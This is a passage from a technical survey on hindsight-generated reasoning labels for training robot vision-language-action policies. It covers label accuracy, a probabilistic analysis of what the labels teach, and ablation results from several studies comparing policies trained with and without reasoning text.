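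What counts as an error also depends on the labelling rules. The pipeline in *From Foundation to Application* (2026) has a list of 18 action types and treats grasping, carrying and releasing an object as one subtask, while Emma-X separates the grasp from the lift. A boundary between grasp and lift would therefore be correct in Emma-X but an error in the other dataset, so error rates from different pipelines are not strictly comparable.

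Checking labels with another model is cheaper but adds that model's own errors. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* had Opus 5 name the object in 207 segments without seeing the labels. It used disagreements with the labels only to find cases worth inspecting, because Opus 5 can misidentify objects too.

### How well the models describe manipulation video

The errors found in these audits partly reflect the limits of the models that write the labels. Choghari, Sansone and colleagues (2026) measured those limits for Scale, a company that produces labelled robot data, in *The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning*. They tested Gemini models on about 2,300 short clips of robots and people handling objects. Human annotators had already cut the clips, and the model had to name the action, the object and, where relevant, the place the object came from or went to. A language model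 compared the captions with human ones and passed a caption only if every part was right.

The best configuration, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 63.7% of the time. The form of the input mattered more than the choice of model. A smaller Gemini model passed 28.7% of the time with plain video, 49.2% with grids of still frames, and 61.0% with close-ups of the hands plus frames from before and after the clip. With plain video, its labels often described the approach instead of the action. In one clip, a person put a knife into a cutlery tray, but the model's label described someone picking the knife up from the table.

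Choghari and colleagues sorted the 890 failures from one version of their system:

| Failure | Captions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb | 326 | 37% |
| Right verb, wrong object or destination | 332 | 37% |
| Badly wrong, such as an invented object | 232 | 26% |

In 82% of the failures, the caption had a wrong object, source or destination, sometimes along with other errors. For scooping, the model always recognised the action, and every failure involved the wrong container. A rationale based on such a caption would explain the right kind of movement but refer to the wrong object.

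The benchmark doesn't score the order of events separately, but two of its findings are relevant to it. The model sometimes reversed an action, captioning a bottle being taken out of a bag as being put in. Still frames don't always show which state came first. More worrying for labelling pipelines, the model's score fell by 3.2 points when it received its own caption for the previous clip. Two-thirds of the new errors in the second clip of a sequence followed a correct caption. In one case, a person placed headphones on the table twice. Given the caption for the first placement, the model captioned the second as a return to the home position, as if the task were over.

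Choghari and colleagues concluded that the model had stopped describing the frames and started predicting what would make sense next. Many labelling pipelines supply similar context, such as a plan or a list of earlier actions. Lu and Pan passed each description on to the next phase and acknowledge that this can carry an unsupported interpretation into later phases of a run.

The 63.7% probably understates how many captions were broadly true. Many of the human captions were deliberately generic, so a model could be marked wrong for naming the brand of what the human caption called a "brown pack". The results also come from single runs of one family of models on a company's internal benchmark. But the test was easier than most real labelling in one respect, because the model didn't have to find where each action began and ended. It also didn't have to explain why the actions were taken.

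### True statements that miss the reason

A label can misdescribe the scene, or it can describe the scene correctly but give the wrong reason for the operator's action. Suppose the label at one step is "the sponge is to the left of the gripper, so move left". A reviewer with the image will reject it if the sponge is on the right, but will pass it if the sponge is on the left, even if the operator moved left for another reason.

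Two operators can produce recordings with identical images, robot states and actions for different reasons. One moves left to get the sponge. The other moves left because the robot's elbow is about to hit a drawer, and then picks up the sponge because it is close. A label saying the operator moved left to get the sponge gives the real reason only in the first case, but a reviewer working from the recording has to judge it the same way in both. More reviewers or a larger sample would not help, because every reviewer would still have only the recording to work from.

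A reviewer can sometimes rule out a reason. *Physical Words* reports that GPT labelled some finger tapping as "click", the name for pressing a button, when the person was only tapping the table during a pause. There was no button, so people could reject the label. If the finger had been resting on a button, they would have had much less evidence against the label.

*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) collected rationales for human and robot demonstrations. Gemini received the instruction, images, earlier actions and a phrase computed from the next second or so of recorded motion, then explained why that motion suited the situation. Much of such an explanation cannot be checked, even when the label is good. Zha and colleagues found that including the phrase gave better-grounded text than images alone. Their prompt also separated what is visible now from what is about to happen, to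 prevent another common error, in which Gemini described a future grasp as complete.

One example shows a person kneading dough in a metal bowl. The explanation is that both palms are on the dough, kneading requires pressing it against the bowl, and the hands pull back before the next stroke. A reviewer could confirm the contact and the direction of the pull from the video. But the person might have pulled back at that moment because the bowl was sliding, and the explanation would seem just as plausible.

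Other pipelines give the labelling model similar hindsight. In *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026), the model that writes the reasoning for one set of simulated runs receives the true sequence of actions and the labels of neighbouring segments. In *Actions as Language* (2025), Gemini receives the images and recorded actions and divides each run into subtasks. The paper reports a manual check of a random subset for the accuracy of the subtasks, motion plans and predicted actions. All three can be compared with the recording, and for that reason none of them reveals the operator's purpose.

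The same limit applies to the text that Google DeepMind's robots generate. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes". If an annotator wrote that sentence for a recorded movement, measurement could confirm that the gripper ended up closer to the clothes, but not that the operator moved it for that reason. According to the report, such text is useful because it lets the trained model break a long instruction into short steps that are easier to turn into movements.

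Zha and colleagues mean their rationales to explain why a motion is appropriate given the physical situation, and could reply that they never tried to recover anyone's thoughts. Explaining the motion is a reasonable aim for training data, because a robot might learn something useful from the explanation whether or not the person had it in mind. However, the reason in the label can come entirely from Gemini, while the action comes from a person who may have had a different reason.

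To find out the operator's reason, someone would have to record it separately, ideally before or during the run. The plans in OneTwoVLA come closest to such a record, because the researchers decided on the subtasks instead of inferring them from the video. But those plans only describe steps like "pour the oil" and don't include the operator's reason for tilting the bottle a little further.

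## What theory says a policy can learn from hindsight labels

A hindsight label may be useful training data even if it gives a reason the operator never had. Probability theory describes fairly exactly what a policy can learn from hindsight labels and what they leave undetermined. The derivations and worked numbers below are original unless a paper is cited, and they use only the standard rules of probability.

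### Opposite orders

At each step of a demonstration, the operator sees the scene *o* and picks an action *a*. Let π(a | o) be how often operators pick that action in that scene. The labeller then looks at the recording and writes the text *z* with probability q(z | o, a). Most labellers also see later steps, and q is then an average over the ways a run can continue after that action. The dataset therefore contains each pair of action and text with probability

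π(a | o) · q(z | o, a)

The policy learns the same pairs in the opposite order, text first.

The reversal occurs even within a single label. The prompt by Zawalski and colleagues has Gemini give each movement first and then the reason for it. The policy learns them in the opposite order, so a trace first gives the reason, that the cup is below the arm, and then "Move down". *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) also prescribes the wording in a labelling prompt for household agents. The labeller already has the action, but must write that it needs to do something and "hence" should choose that action. The prompt forbids "I choose action XYZ because", which would be more accurate.

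*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names the two orders with terms from statistics. The "prior" generates reasoning and then an action, as a robot must, while the "posterior" explains a known action in hindsight. The method uses both to select labels that help predict the action. It treats the reasoning as a latent (unobserved) variable because no one can check whether a given thought informed a movement.

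### What a perfect fit learns

Suppose a network had unlimited data and matched it perfectly. It would generate each text as often as the labeller wrote it for that scene:

p(z | o) = Σₐ π(a | o) · q(z | o, a)

Bayes' rule then gives the action that follows the text:

p(a | z, o) = π(a | o) · q(z | o, a) / p(z | o)

On the robot, the policy generates its own text, so its overall behaviour is the average over all the texts it might generate:

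Σ_z p(z | o) · p(a | z, o) = Σ_z π(a | o) · q(z | o, a) = π(a | o)

The last step holds because the probabilities of everything the labeller might write add up to 1. In the situations the dataset covers, the reasoning policy therefore picks each action exactly as often as the operators did. A perfect policy trained without text would do the same, so the text doesn't improve perfect imitation in those situations.

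If reasoning labels raise success rates, the gain must come from imperfect fitting or from generalisation to new situations, both of which are plausible. Suppose a dataset shows 20 kinds of object, each in only a few of nine places on a table. A policy could learn to find each object, learn from all 20 together how to reach each place, and combine the two to reach an object in a place where the dataset never shows it. A network could do this without reasoning labels, but labels that give the object's position make it more likely.

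How much a policy gains from labels can also depend on how it represents actions. If half the operators pass a bowl on the left and half on the right, a policy that can only output an average movement will steer the gripper into the bowl. If it first generates the label "go left", it only has to average over the operators who went left. Policies with action tokens or flow matching can represent both routes without the label, so they should gain less.

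### How hindsight text can steer

Take one scene in which operators go left 70% of the time. The labeller writes only "left" or "right", and names the direction taken with 90% accuracy. Out of 100 recorded steps, 63 are left movements with the label "left" and 7 are left movements with the label "right". Of the 30 right movements, 27 have the label "right" and 3 have the label "left". A perfectly trained policy therefore has

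p(left | "left") = 63/66 ≈ 0.95

p(left | "right") = 7/34 ≈ 0.21

The policy generates "left" 66% of the time, so its overall chance of moving left is 0.66 × 0.95 + 0.34 × 0.21 = 0.70, as the derivation requires. But if a person overwrites "left" with "right", the chance of a right movement rises from about 5% to 79%. The words affect how the robot moves even though the labeller wrote all of them after the movement was over.

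In the recordings, the operator's movement came first and determined the label, so rewriting the label would not have changed the movement. The trained policy generates the label first and uses it to predict the movement, so errors in the label can change what the robot does. For example, if faulty text generation made the policy write "left" only half the time, it would go left 58% of the time instead of 70%.

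The size of the effect depends on how much the operators varied. The labeller in the table is still 90% accurate. The last column shows how many bits the average training loss on the action falls by when the policy makes the best use of the text.

| Operators who go left | Policy goes left after "left" | Policy goes left after "right" | Loss saved by using the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
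| 70% | 95% | 21% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 99% | 50% | 0.21 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 92% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

When operators always go left, the text adds no information about the action, so using it does not lower the loss. The labeller still mistakenly writes "right" on one step in ten, so the policy learns to disregard the word. An error-free labeller would never write "right" in that scene, so the policy would learn nothing there about how to respond to it.

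Many steps in robot datasets probably belong near the bottom of the table, because most operators would make the same broad movement given the instruction and a clear view of the objects. Reasoning text should matter more when the scene leaves a choice, such as which of two cups to fetch first.

### When the text and the image disagree

Suppose the carrot is plainly on the left, and someone replaces the trace with "the carrot is on the right, so move right". The formula for p(a | z, o) predicts the policy's response only if the training data include such text for such a scene. Otherwise, p(z | o) is zero, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and a policy that imitates the data perfectly could respond in any way.

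One policy might take its direction from the image and ignore the text, while another does the reverse. If every label matches both the scene and the movement, the two policies choose the same action at every training step, so their action losses are identical. Training could produce either policy or a mixture, depending on factors such as the network's design, its starting weights and which pattern it learns first. A short phrase in a fixed format may be easier to use than a direction in an image, which would favour the text. A network that learned to act from images before it received any labels would probably start out favouring the image.

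A few conflicting examples would not change much. Suppose one label in 1,000 conflicts with the operator's action, and on those steps the policy that follows the text gives that action a probability of 5%, while the other policy gives it 95%. The difference is 4.2 bits on each such step but only 0.004 bits on average over the dataset, so handling conflicts better would barely lower the loss. Using the text in the 70% example saved 0.46 bits per step, roughly a hundred times as much.

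Careful labelling makes this problem worse in one respect. Zawalski and colleagues' prompt kept contradictions out of the labels, but a policy could have learned which source to trust only from examples that contained them.

Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain the same matching labels. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes the same problem for policies without reasoning text. A policy can rely on features that merely accompany the operator's real cues and still predict held-out actions well. The mistake shows up when the policy takes control, because its own actions then change what it sees.

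Foutter and colleagues define when text carries a decision completely. Their example is a driving policy whose trace contains the decision "lane keeping". If someone overwrites it with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the image must not restore the original action by another route. Ordinary hindsight training does not impose this condition. In the table above, when 99% of operators went left, the perfectly trained policy still goes left 92% of the time when its sentence is "right", because π(a | o) remains in the formula. That may be good behaviour, since a robot that overrules a mistaken sentence is safer than one that follows it, but the sentence is then an incomplete account of the decision.

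Foutter and colleagues also prove that the scene, each part of the trace and the action must agree for text to carry a decision in their sense, but that this agreement is not enough, because the policy can still choose the action without using the text.

### Labels that depend on what happens next

A robot is told to "fetch the spoon" and faces two closed drawers. In the demonstration, the operator knew where the spoon was and opened the left drawer. The labeller saw the whole run and wrote "the spoon is in the left drawer, so open the left drawer" for the moment before the drawer opened, when the image didn't show where the spoon was.

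If the spoon was on the left in half the demonstrations, a perfectly trained policy generates a statement that the spoon is on the left in half its runs, then opens the left drawer. In the other half, it places the spoon on the right in its statement, with equal confidence. Across many runs the statements have the correct frequencies and always agree with the actions, but each one is a guess worded as an observation.

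In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this kind of error for models that learn from an expert with extra information. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained only on the expert's choices and their results has to pick at random. But after picking box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is still one half. It does so because box 1 held the prize every time the expert opened it in the training data.

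They call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own choice as evidence about a hidden fact. Their remedy comes from causal statistics. If θ is the box with the prize, the model should use

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

where do(a) means that the model itself set the action, without knowing θ. Opening a box does not move the prize, so the choice should not change any belief about where the prize is.

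Ortega and colleagues also tried the idea on a simulated gambling machine with five arms, where the model copied an expert who picked the best arm 60% of the time. They ran each method three times, for twenty rounds each. When the imitator treated its past choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, because each time it chose an arm, that arm looked more like an expert's pick. When it treated its past choices as interventions, it chose the best arm most of the time by the end of all three runs.

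The analysis covers actions and ordinary language-model output, but it applies directly to robot reasoning traces. The policy treats its generated sentence about the spoon as if it came from someone who had looked inside the drawer. If the policy keeps its plan for several steps to save time, it may open the drawer and see that it is empty while the old sentence is still in its context. The training data contain no such case, so the loss again does not determine whether the policy should follow the sentence or what it sees.

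The error shrinks when the observation already contains the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues point out that in many domains the observations are rich enough to make the effect negligible. This is probably true of most of BridgeData's tabletop scenes, where the objects are in plain view. Closed containers, objects hidden behind others and the intentions of nearby people are harder cases.

Driving has many such cases. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a driving policy from the chip company NVIDIA, criticises earlier datasets for showing labellers the entire video, so that their explanations cite events the car could not yet have seen. Suppose a driver slows beside a parked van, and two seconds later a child steps out. If the label gives the child as the reason for slowing, the policy learns to mention unseen children beside parked vans, as often as children appeared there in the recordings.

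NVIDIA's pipeline splits each video at a keyframe, the moment of decision. Labellers choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, and may cite only evidence from before the keyframe. This prevents them from citing causes that appear only later, but the labels are still hindsight labels, because labellers take the decision from the car's first action after the keyframe and then look for earlier evidence that would justify it.

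A related problem arises when a label reflects luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines policies that learn to act given a desired score. When outcomes depend partly on chance, some successful recordings show gambles that worked by luck, so asking for a high score can lead the policy to gamble when a safe action would be better. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) considers any training variable that depends on the future and argues for separating what the agent controls from what it does not.

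A reasoning label such as "the grip is secure" is a variable of this kind when its writer has already watched the object stay in the gripper. A policy that generates the sentence as often as it occurs in the recordings still copies the operators on average. But if a person inserts the sentence, hoping for a firm grip, the policy produces the actions that preceded firm grips in the recordings, including careless ones that succeeded by luck.

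### Movement labels that restate the action

Movement labels have the opposite fault, because they contain little besides the action. A perfectly trained policy generates "move left" as often as operators went left. That phrase sets the direction, and the action tokens then supply the distance and finer details.

In that sense the text does determine the movement, but only because the policy now outputs part of the action as words. The policy may have predicted the phrase directly from the image, just as an ordinary VLA predicts its action.

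The rationale is in a weaker position. Gemini, which wrote Zawalski and colleagues' rationales, knew the movements only from the list of phrases. Write *r* for the rationale and *m* for the movement phrase. Once the phrase is in the context, the rationale has almost nothing to add about the action:

p(a | r, m, o) ≈ p(a | m, o)

The equality is only approximate, because Gemini also saw the phrases for other steps, which contain a little information about the current step. The rationale can therefore affect the arm mainly by changing which phrase the policy generates next. If an experimenter edited the rationale but kept "move left", even a perfectly trained policy would hardly change the arm's motion.

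The label "stop" rules out large movements but doesn't specify which small movement to make. The policy has to get that from the image or from any useful information in the rest of the text.

Lin and colleagues examine the same issue through the training loss. When the text comes first, the policy learns to predict the action with the correct label already in its context, whereas in the reverse order it must predict the action from the image and instruction alone. If the context already includes "move left", the loss on the action provides little training signal about which scenes call for a left movement. That signal comes from the loss on the phrase instead. Lin and colleagues suggest that this shift may help a network that is weak at interpreting images and hinder a strong one, but they present the derivation as an interpretation, not as proof that text-first training damages what the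 network learns from images.

### Reasons that no camera recorded

Take again the operator who moves left because the robot's elbow is about to hit a drawer, and let θ now stand for that real reason. The labeller has only the recording, so

q(z | recording, θ) = q(z | recording)

and the label contains no information about θ beyond what the recording already held. A stronger labelling model can only make a more sensible guess.

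This matters for imitation because the hidden reason may stop applying. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives the standard example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A hazard causes the braking, but an imitator that sees the light and not the hazard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. In *CIVIL* (2025), a person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to infer the cup's position from a nearby bowl, which works well until someone moves the bowl.

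A correct reason in the label would help in all of these cases, which is much of the appeal of reasoning labels. But a labeller working from the same images can be confused in the same way. It might well give the light as the reason for braking, and the policy would then learn the wrong cue in words as well as in movements.

Human annotators reduce such mistakes but don't eliminate them. *CASCADE* (2026) provides 2,066 real driving clips with causal links written by human experts, for judging automatic labels. It describes these links as attributions, not causes verified by intervention. They record why an action occurred, but not why an alternative did not. Testing the driver's reason would require information about alternatives, such as whether the driver would still have braked if the pedestrian had not been there.

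Ortega and colleagues write that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions." They argue that where actions depended on hidden facts, demonstrations alone are not enough in general, even if the dataset contains every possible sequence. The learner also needs hypotheses about the hidden facts, and a hindsight rationale is one such hypothesis.

### Rationalising or reasoning

Some researchers conclude that hindsight labels teach a model to rationalise. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, though for language models rather than robots. They argue that a labelling model that can see the answer writes a confident, direct path to it. The student then has to reason without the answer, which might require exploring and turning back.

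Researchers measured the labelling model's dependence on the answer by how much seeing it reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. Telling the model not to reveal the answer made its text overlap slightly less with the answer, but increased this dependence by about 11%.

In Peng and colleagues' tests, the language model Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on ordinary hindsight reasoning. But the training questions contained little comparable mathematics, so some of the loss would probably have occurred wherever the reasoning came from. In a more direct comparison, which used 16,000 questions and the general benchmark ArenaHard, how the labeller used the answer mattered more than whether it could see it. Training on ordinary hindsight reasoning gave a score of 44.0, and training on reasoning written without the answer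 gave 45.2. Peng and colleagues' own method, in which the labeller sees the answer but first outlines the steps in abstract terms, gave 48.2.

The opposing view is that the origin of a label does not fix the role of the text at run time. Textbook authors know the answer before they write the worked solution, and students learn real methods from them. Statistics has a similar argument. Ganai and colleagues use a standard inequality for latent variables, which in the notation above reads

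log p(a | o) ≥ E_{z∼q} [ log p(z, a | o) − log q(z | o, a) ]

The left side measures how well the policy predicts the operator's action after averaging over its possible texts. On the right, E is the average over the labeller's texts. The last term is fixed once the labels are written, so ordinary training on text and action raises a lower bound on the quality of the imitation. Inferring explanations from outcomes is a legitimate way to fit such models, and the mathematics does not require the explanation to come before the action.

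Experiments suggest that this view could be right. Lin and colleagues found that wrong text badly disrupted a driving policy's decisions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that a corrupted instruction lowered a simulated robot arm's success rate, and that correct text recovered much of the loss.

The 70% example refutes the strong claim that text written in hindsight can only describe. Peng and colleagues' weaker claim still holds, because labels written with knowledge of the answer can teach a policy to sound confident without grounds. Both views can be true of the same robot. If it generates "the spoon is in the left drawer" and then opens that drawer because of the sentence, its text controls the arm even though the reason it gives is invented.

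## What changes when policies are trained with the labels

Reasoning labels can help a policy only where it fits its demonstrations imperfectly or meets situations they don't cover. Real policies do both, so researchers have to measure how much the labels help. They train several policies on the same demonstrations, vary how each one uses the labels, and count how often each completes its tasks.

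### The first comparison on a real arm

Zawalski and colleagues ran each of five policies 314 times on a real WidowX arm, with the camera in a familiar position for roughly half the runs and an unfamiliar one for the rest. Many tasks went beyond the training data, some with new objects and others with indirect instructions such as "put the edible object in the bowl".

The closest comparison was with OpenVLA trained on the same BridgeData demonstrations without reasoning text. With the familiar camera view, OpenVLA succeeded in 44% of runs and the reasoning policy in 66%. With the unfamiliar view, the figures were 30% and 64%. The standard errors were about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. RT-2-X, which has 55 billion parameters and was trained on more robot data, succeeded in 47% of runs with the familiar view and 48% with the unfamiliar one.

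Another version of the policy generated text about subtasks only, without movement phrases, gripper positions or object boxes. It succeeded in 48% of runs with either camera view. That was hardly better than no text with the familiar view but 18 points better with the unfamiliar one, where adding the remaining fields brought a further gain of about the same size. These figures suggest that plain subtask text helped when the camera had moved, although Zawalski and colleagues stress the value of text tied to the scene.

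The average gains combine very different results on individual tasks. With the familiar view, success at moving a mushroom to a measuring tape or a bottle of detergent rose from 10% to 100%, while success at putting a mushroom in a tall cup fell from 80% to 30%. These figures are rough because each comes from about ten runs. In SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates real robot scenes, a version of the policy fine-tuned from a more broadly trained OpenVLA did no better than OpenVLA without reasoning. It also generated more faulty text there than on real images.

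Unlike OpenVLA, the reasoning policy had learned from the labels and generated text before acting, and either difference could have produced the gain. In a small test of the text generation, the policy had a 72% success rate when it kept the high-level parts of the text fixed for five steps at a time, against 63% when it rewrote everything at every step. With only 25 runs, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the robot did not need a new plan for each movement.

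### Three explanations and a policy for each

Chen and colleagues set out to find why the labels help. They considered three explanations and trained policies to isolate each one.

The first is that learning to write labels improves the network's internal representations, so a policy should keep much of the benefit without generating text on the robot. Chen and colleagues tested this with three training methods:

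- In reasoning pre-training, the network learns to write labels first and then learns only actions.
- In co-training, it learns both at once but from separate examples, so the actions never follow the text.
- In reasoning dropout, the text comes before the action as usual, but each training example loses a random number of its reasoning steps, sometimes all of them.

The labels might instead work as a curriculum. Going from "move left" to an action is easier than going from an image to an action, so a network could learn the easier step first. To test this, Chen and colleagues used a method they call scaffolding, in which they gave the network labels to read in some training examples but never trained it to write them.

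The third explanation is that text simply gives the network more computation, since the network does some processing for every token. To test this, they replaced the text with 50 to 350 copies of a meaningless token, a full stop.

Most of the tests used LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and MiniVLA, a policy with one billion parameters. Chen and colleagues tested each policy on the standard tasks, then with objects starting outside their usual areas, and then with distracting objects added as well. They ran each policy 13,500 times, for a total of 121,500 runs. They then tested the most promising methods on a real WidowX arm using the larger OpenVLA, with 444 runs across four policies.

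| Policy | Text on the robot | LIBERO-90 average | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | None | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full reasoning | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | None | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | None | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | None | 70.3% | Not tested |
| Co-training | None | 69.3% | Not tested |
| Meaningless tokens | 100 to 300 full stops | 63.4% to 63.9% | Not tested |

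The meaningless tokens made the policy worse, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain. But this result doesn't fully rule out the third explanation. A network that writes "the carrot is on the left" can use that text in later computation, whereas a row of identical full stops stores nothing for it to use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of computation are not equivalent.

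Reasoning dropout came within 0.2 points of full reasoning on LIBERO-90 without generating any reasoning text at test time. It gained nine points over the standard VLA, while scaffolding and co-training each gained only two or three. Scaffolding gives the network the labels as input without training it to generate them, and co-training trains it to generate the labels but not to use them to predict an action. In these simulations, the network benefited most from learning to do both in the same example, as it does with dropout.

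Chen and colleagues suspect that co-training fails because the network learns the two jobs in largely separate parameters. Pre-training avoids this because the network must adapt parameters it has already used for the labels. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because pre-training added 100,000 training steps to the 200,000 the other simulated policies received, although the co-trained policy had batches twice as large.

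The standard errors on LIBERO-90 are about 0.4 points, which is what the number of runs alone would produce. They don't include the variation from training the same policy again, so a gap of two or three points is less certain than it looks.

### The same policy with its text switched off

On the real arm, full reasoning did better than dropout, 77.5% to 60.4%. The comparison is unusually direct because Chen and colleagues used the policy released by Zawalski and colleagues for both, rather than training a new one for dropout. Many steps in the public BridgeData labels have no reasoning text, so that policy had already learned from examples with and without it. Chen and colleagues made it skip the text by starting its output at "ACTION:".

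With its text generation switched off, the policy did about 10 points better than the standard VLA. Switching text generation on added another 17 points. The first gain is about one and a half standard errors and the second is nearly three, so the evidence is stronger for the gain from generating text than for the gain that remains without it.

Without text, the arm more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When the target was on a raised platform, the arm succeeded in 58% of runs with text and 25% without. When it had to reach for a ketchup bottle, wrench or mallet, it succeeded in 67% with text and 22% without. But it did worse with text when placing objects to the left or right of other objects, succeeding in 75% of runs with text and 100% without. Each figure comes from a small number of runs.

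Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the simulator and real-arm results to the variety of the data. LIBERO-90 has only 90 tasks, and the plans and object lists for any one task barely change, so a network can memorise them and has little to gain from writing them out. BridgeData contains far more varied tasks, and the tests on the real arm included objects that aren't in the dataset.

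The 17 points may overstate the value of the text, because the policy had been trained to act with the text switched off only on steps where a label happened to be missing. The policy pre-trained on labels was fully trained to act without text, and it reached 69.4%. Full reasoning still scored 8 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 6 points. A text-free policy with better training might have closed most of the gap.

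Generating text also slows the policy down. Even on faster hardware, the full reasoning policy chose about one action a second, compared with three or four for a standard VLA. Chen and colleagues recommend full reasoning when success matters most and the text-free methods when speed matters most.

### Which parts of a label help

The labels in these experiments mixed plans, reasons, bounding boxes and movement phrases. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* separates them by training each policy to write only selected types of label before its action tokens. Every policy started from the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The paper's experiments used VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes unfamiliar object categories, altered textures and instructions that require common sense.

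The table gives the success rate without reasoning text, then the change in percentage points for each choice of fields. In the second and third columns of figures, the policy first trained on labelled BridgeData. The third column also adds reasoning dropout, which removed the text from half the examples.

| Fields | VLABench only | BridgeData first | BridgeData first, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
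| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Rationale for the subtask | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement phrase | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Future path of the gripper | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Current gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Movement phrase and rationale | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
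| All fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Only the movement phrase and the future path helped on their own. The path, which the paper calls a point trajectory, marks the motion on the image as a series of pixels. Both fields restate what the robot did next, so a policy that writes either one is roughly predicting its action.

A label such as "move left 9 cm" can help a policy by serving as a rough draft of the action. The policies in this experiment output their actions as FAST tokens, which compress a short series of movements into a code. The phrase is probably easier to predict from an image than the code is, and once the policy has produced the phrase, the code is easier to predict too. This explanation of the gain doesn't require any reasoning about why the arm should go left.

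Using the rationale as the only field lowered success slightly, but adding it to the movement phrase raised success by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Probability theory predicts a small effect when the movement phrase already gives the direction. The best results without BridgeData came from using every field, so the descriptive fields may still help a policy that also generates text about its motion.

The boxes and gripper positions lowered scores the most. In VLABench, where software could take them from the simulator, the drop was about one point. In BridgeData, they were much noisier, and the resulting "CoT contamination" lowered scores by about six points. Dropout reduced the drop to a point or less, presumably because the policy was also trained to act without faulty coordinates preceding the action.

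This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier work on the real arm, where boxes from a detector were part of the most successful policy. Chen and colleagues show runs in which a correct box around an unfamiliar object preceded a correct grasp. The movement phrases in those labels may have helped more than the bad boxes hurt. Boxes may also matter more when the robot has to find an object it has never seen. Neither study tested boxes alone on a real robot.

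The exact figures in the table should be read with caution. The paper gives no error bars. In another of its experiments, the same vision-language model averaged 24.4% on VLABench without labels, compared with 19.0% in the table, and the full set of labels added 3.8 points rather than 8.2. In the table, adding the goal lowered success by exactly 1.2 points on each of VLABench's five groups of tasks, and adding the plan lowered it by exactly 0.8 on each, which is odd because results from separate trials normally vary more. The contrast between motion fields and descriptive ones is plausible, but it rests largely on this one set of experiments, and another team should repeat them.

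The effect of the labels also varied with the model trained on them. On the familiar VLABench tasks, the full labels raised the success rate of a policy built on Qwen3-VL-8B from 24.8% to 40.8%, but lowered the rate of a policy built on the weaker PaliGemma-2 from 26.8% to 15.4%. Lin and colleagues had suggested the opposite from their analysis of the training loss, that text-first training might help a network that interprets images poorly and hinder a strong one. The labels may hurt a weak model because it writes worse text, and its mistakes then come just before the action.

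### More labels, and a policy that can skip them

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* tested whether more labelled data helps a policy that writes text and then FAST tokens. Training first on labelled BridgeData mostly gave gains of about a point or less. Success fell as three more labelled datasets were added. With all four, it was 2.2 to 3.6 points lower on VLABench and 1.6 to 2.4 points lower on LIBERO than without this initial training. The policy used reasoning dropout throughout, but this didn't prevent the decline.

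The paper attributes the problem to the reasoning text. Long traces contain errors, and each error becomes part of the input from which the policy predicts its action tokens. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because each added dataset also introduced different cameras and tasks, and often a different robot. A fair comparison would require training the same policy on the same four datasets without the labels, but the scaling results include no such run.

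ERVLA is a different kind of policy that uses an action expert. Half of its training examples include reasoning text, but by default it generates none on the robot. Its success rose steadily as the labelled data grew. The way a policy gets from text to action therefore made a difference, and the recordings were not the whole problem.

ERVLA was also tested on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, wording, layout and other details of familiar simulated tasks. It succeeded in 86.9% of runs, compared with 70.8% for the same design trained without reasoning labels. Since ERVLA generated no text in this test, the 16-point gain comes from training on the labels and not from generating reasoning during the run.

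That gain depends on another part of the design. During training, ERVLA has an extra branch that proposes five possible movements and predicts how far each is from the recorded one. With the labels but without this branch, success was 61.9%, lower than with the branch and no labels. The pattern is most striking when the robot starts in an unusual position:

| Training | Success from unusual starting positions |
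|---|---|
| Labels, no extra branch | 42.8% |
| Extra branch, no labels | 43.2% |
| Both | 75.3% |

The labels therefore helped a great deal in combination with a second training signal that tied the network's internal states to movement, but they should not get sole credit for the 16 points. The policy π0.5, which has a different training recipe, scored 85.5% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly less than ERVLA. On a real robot, with 100 runs each, ERVLA succeeded in 55% and π0.5 in 53%. The gap on the real robot was larger for indirect instructions such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", where ERVLA succeeded in 42% of runs and π0.5 in 31%.

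### Hiding the text from the part that acts

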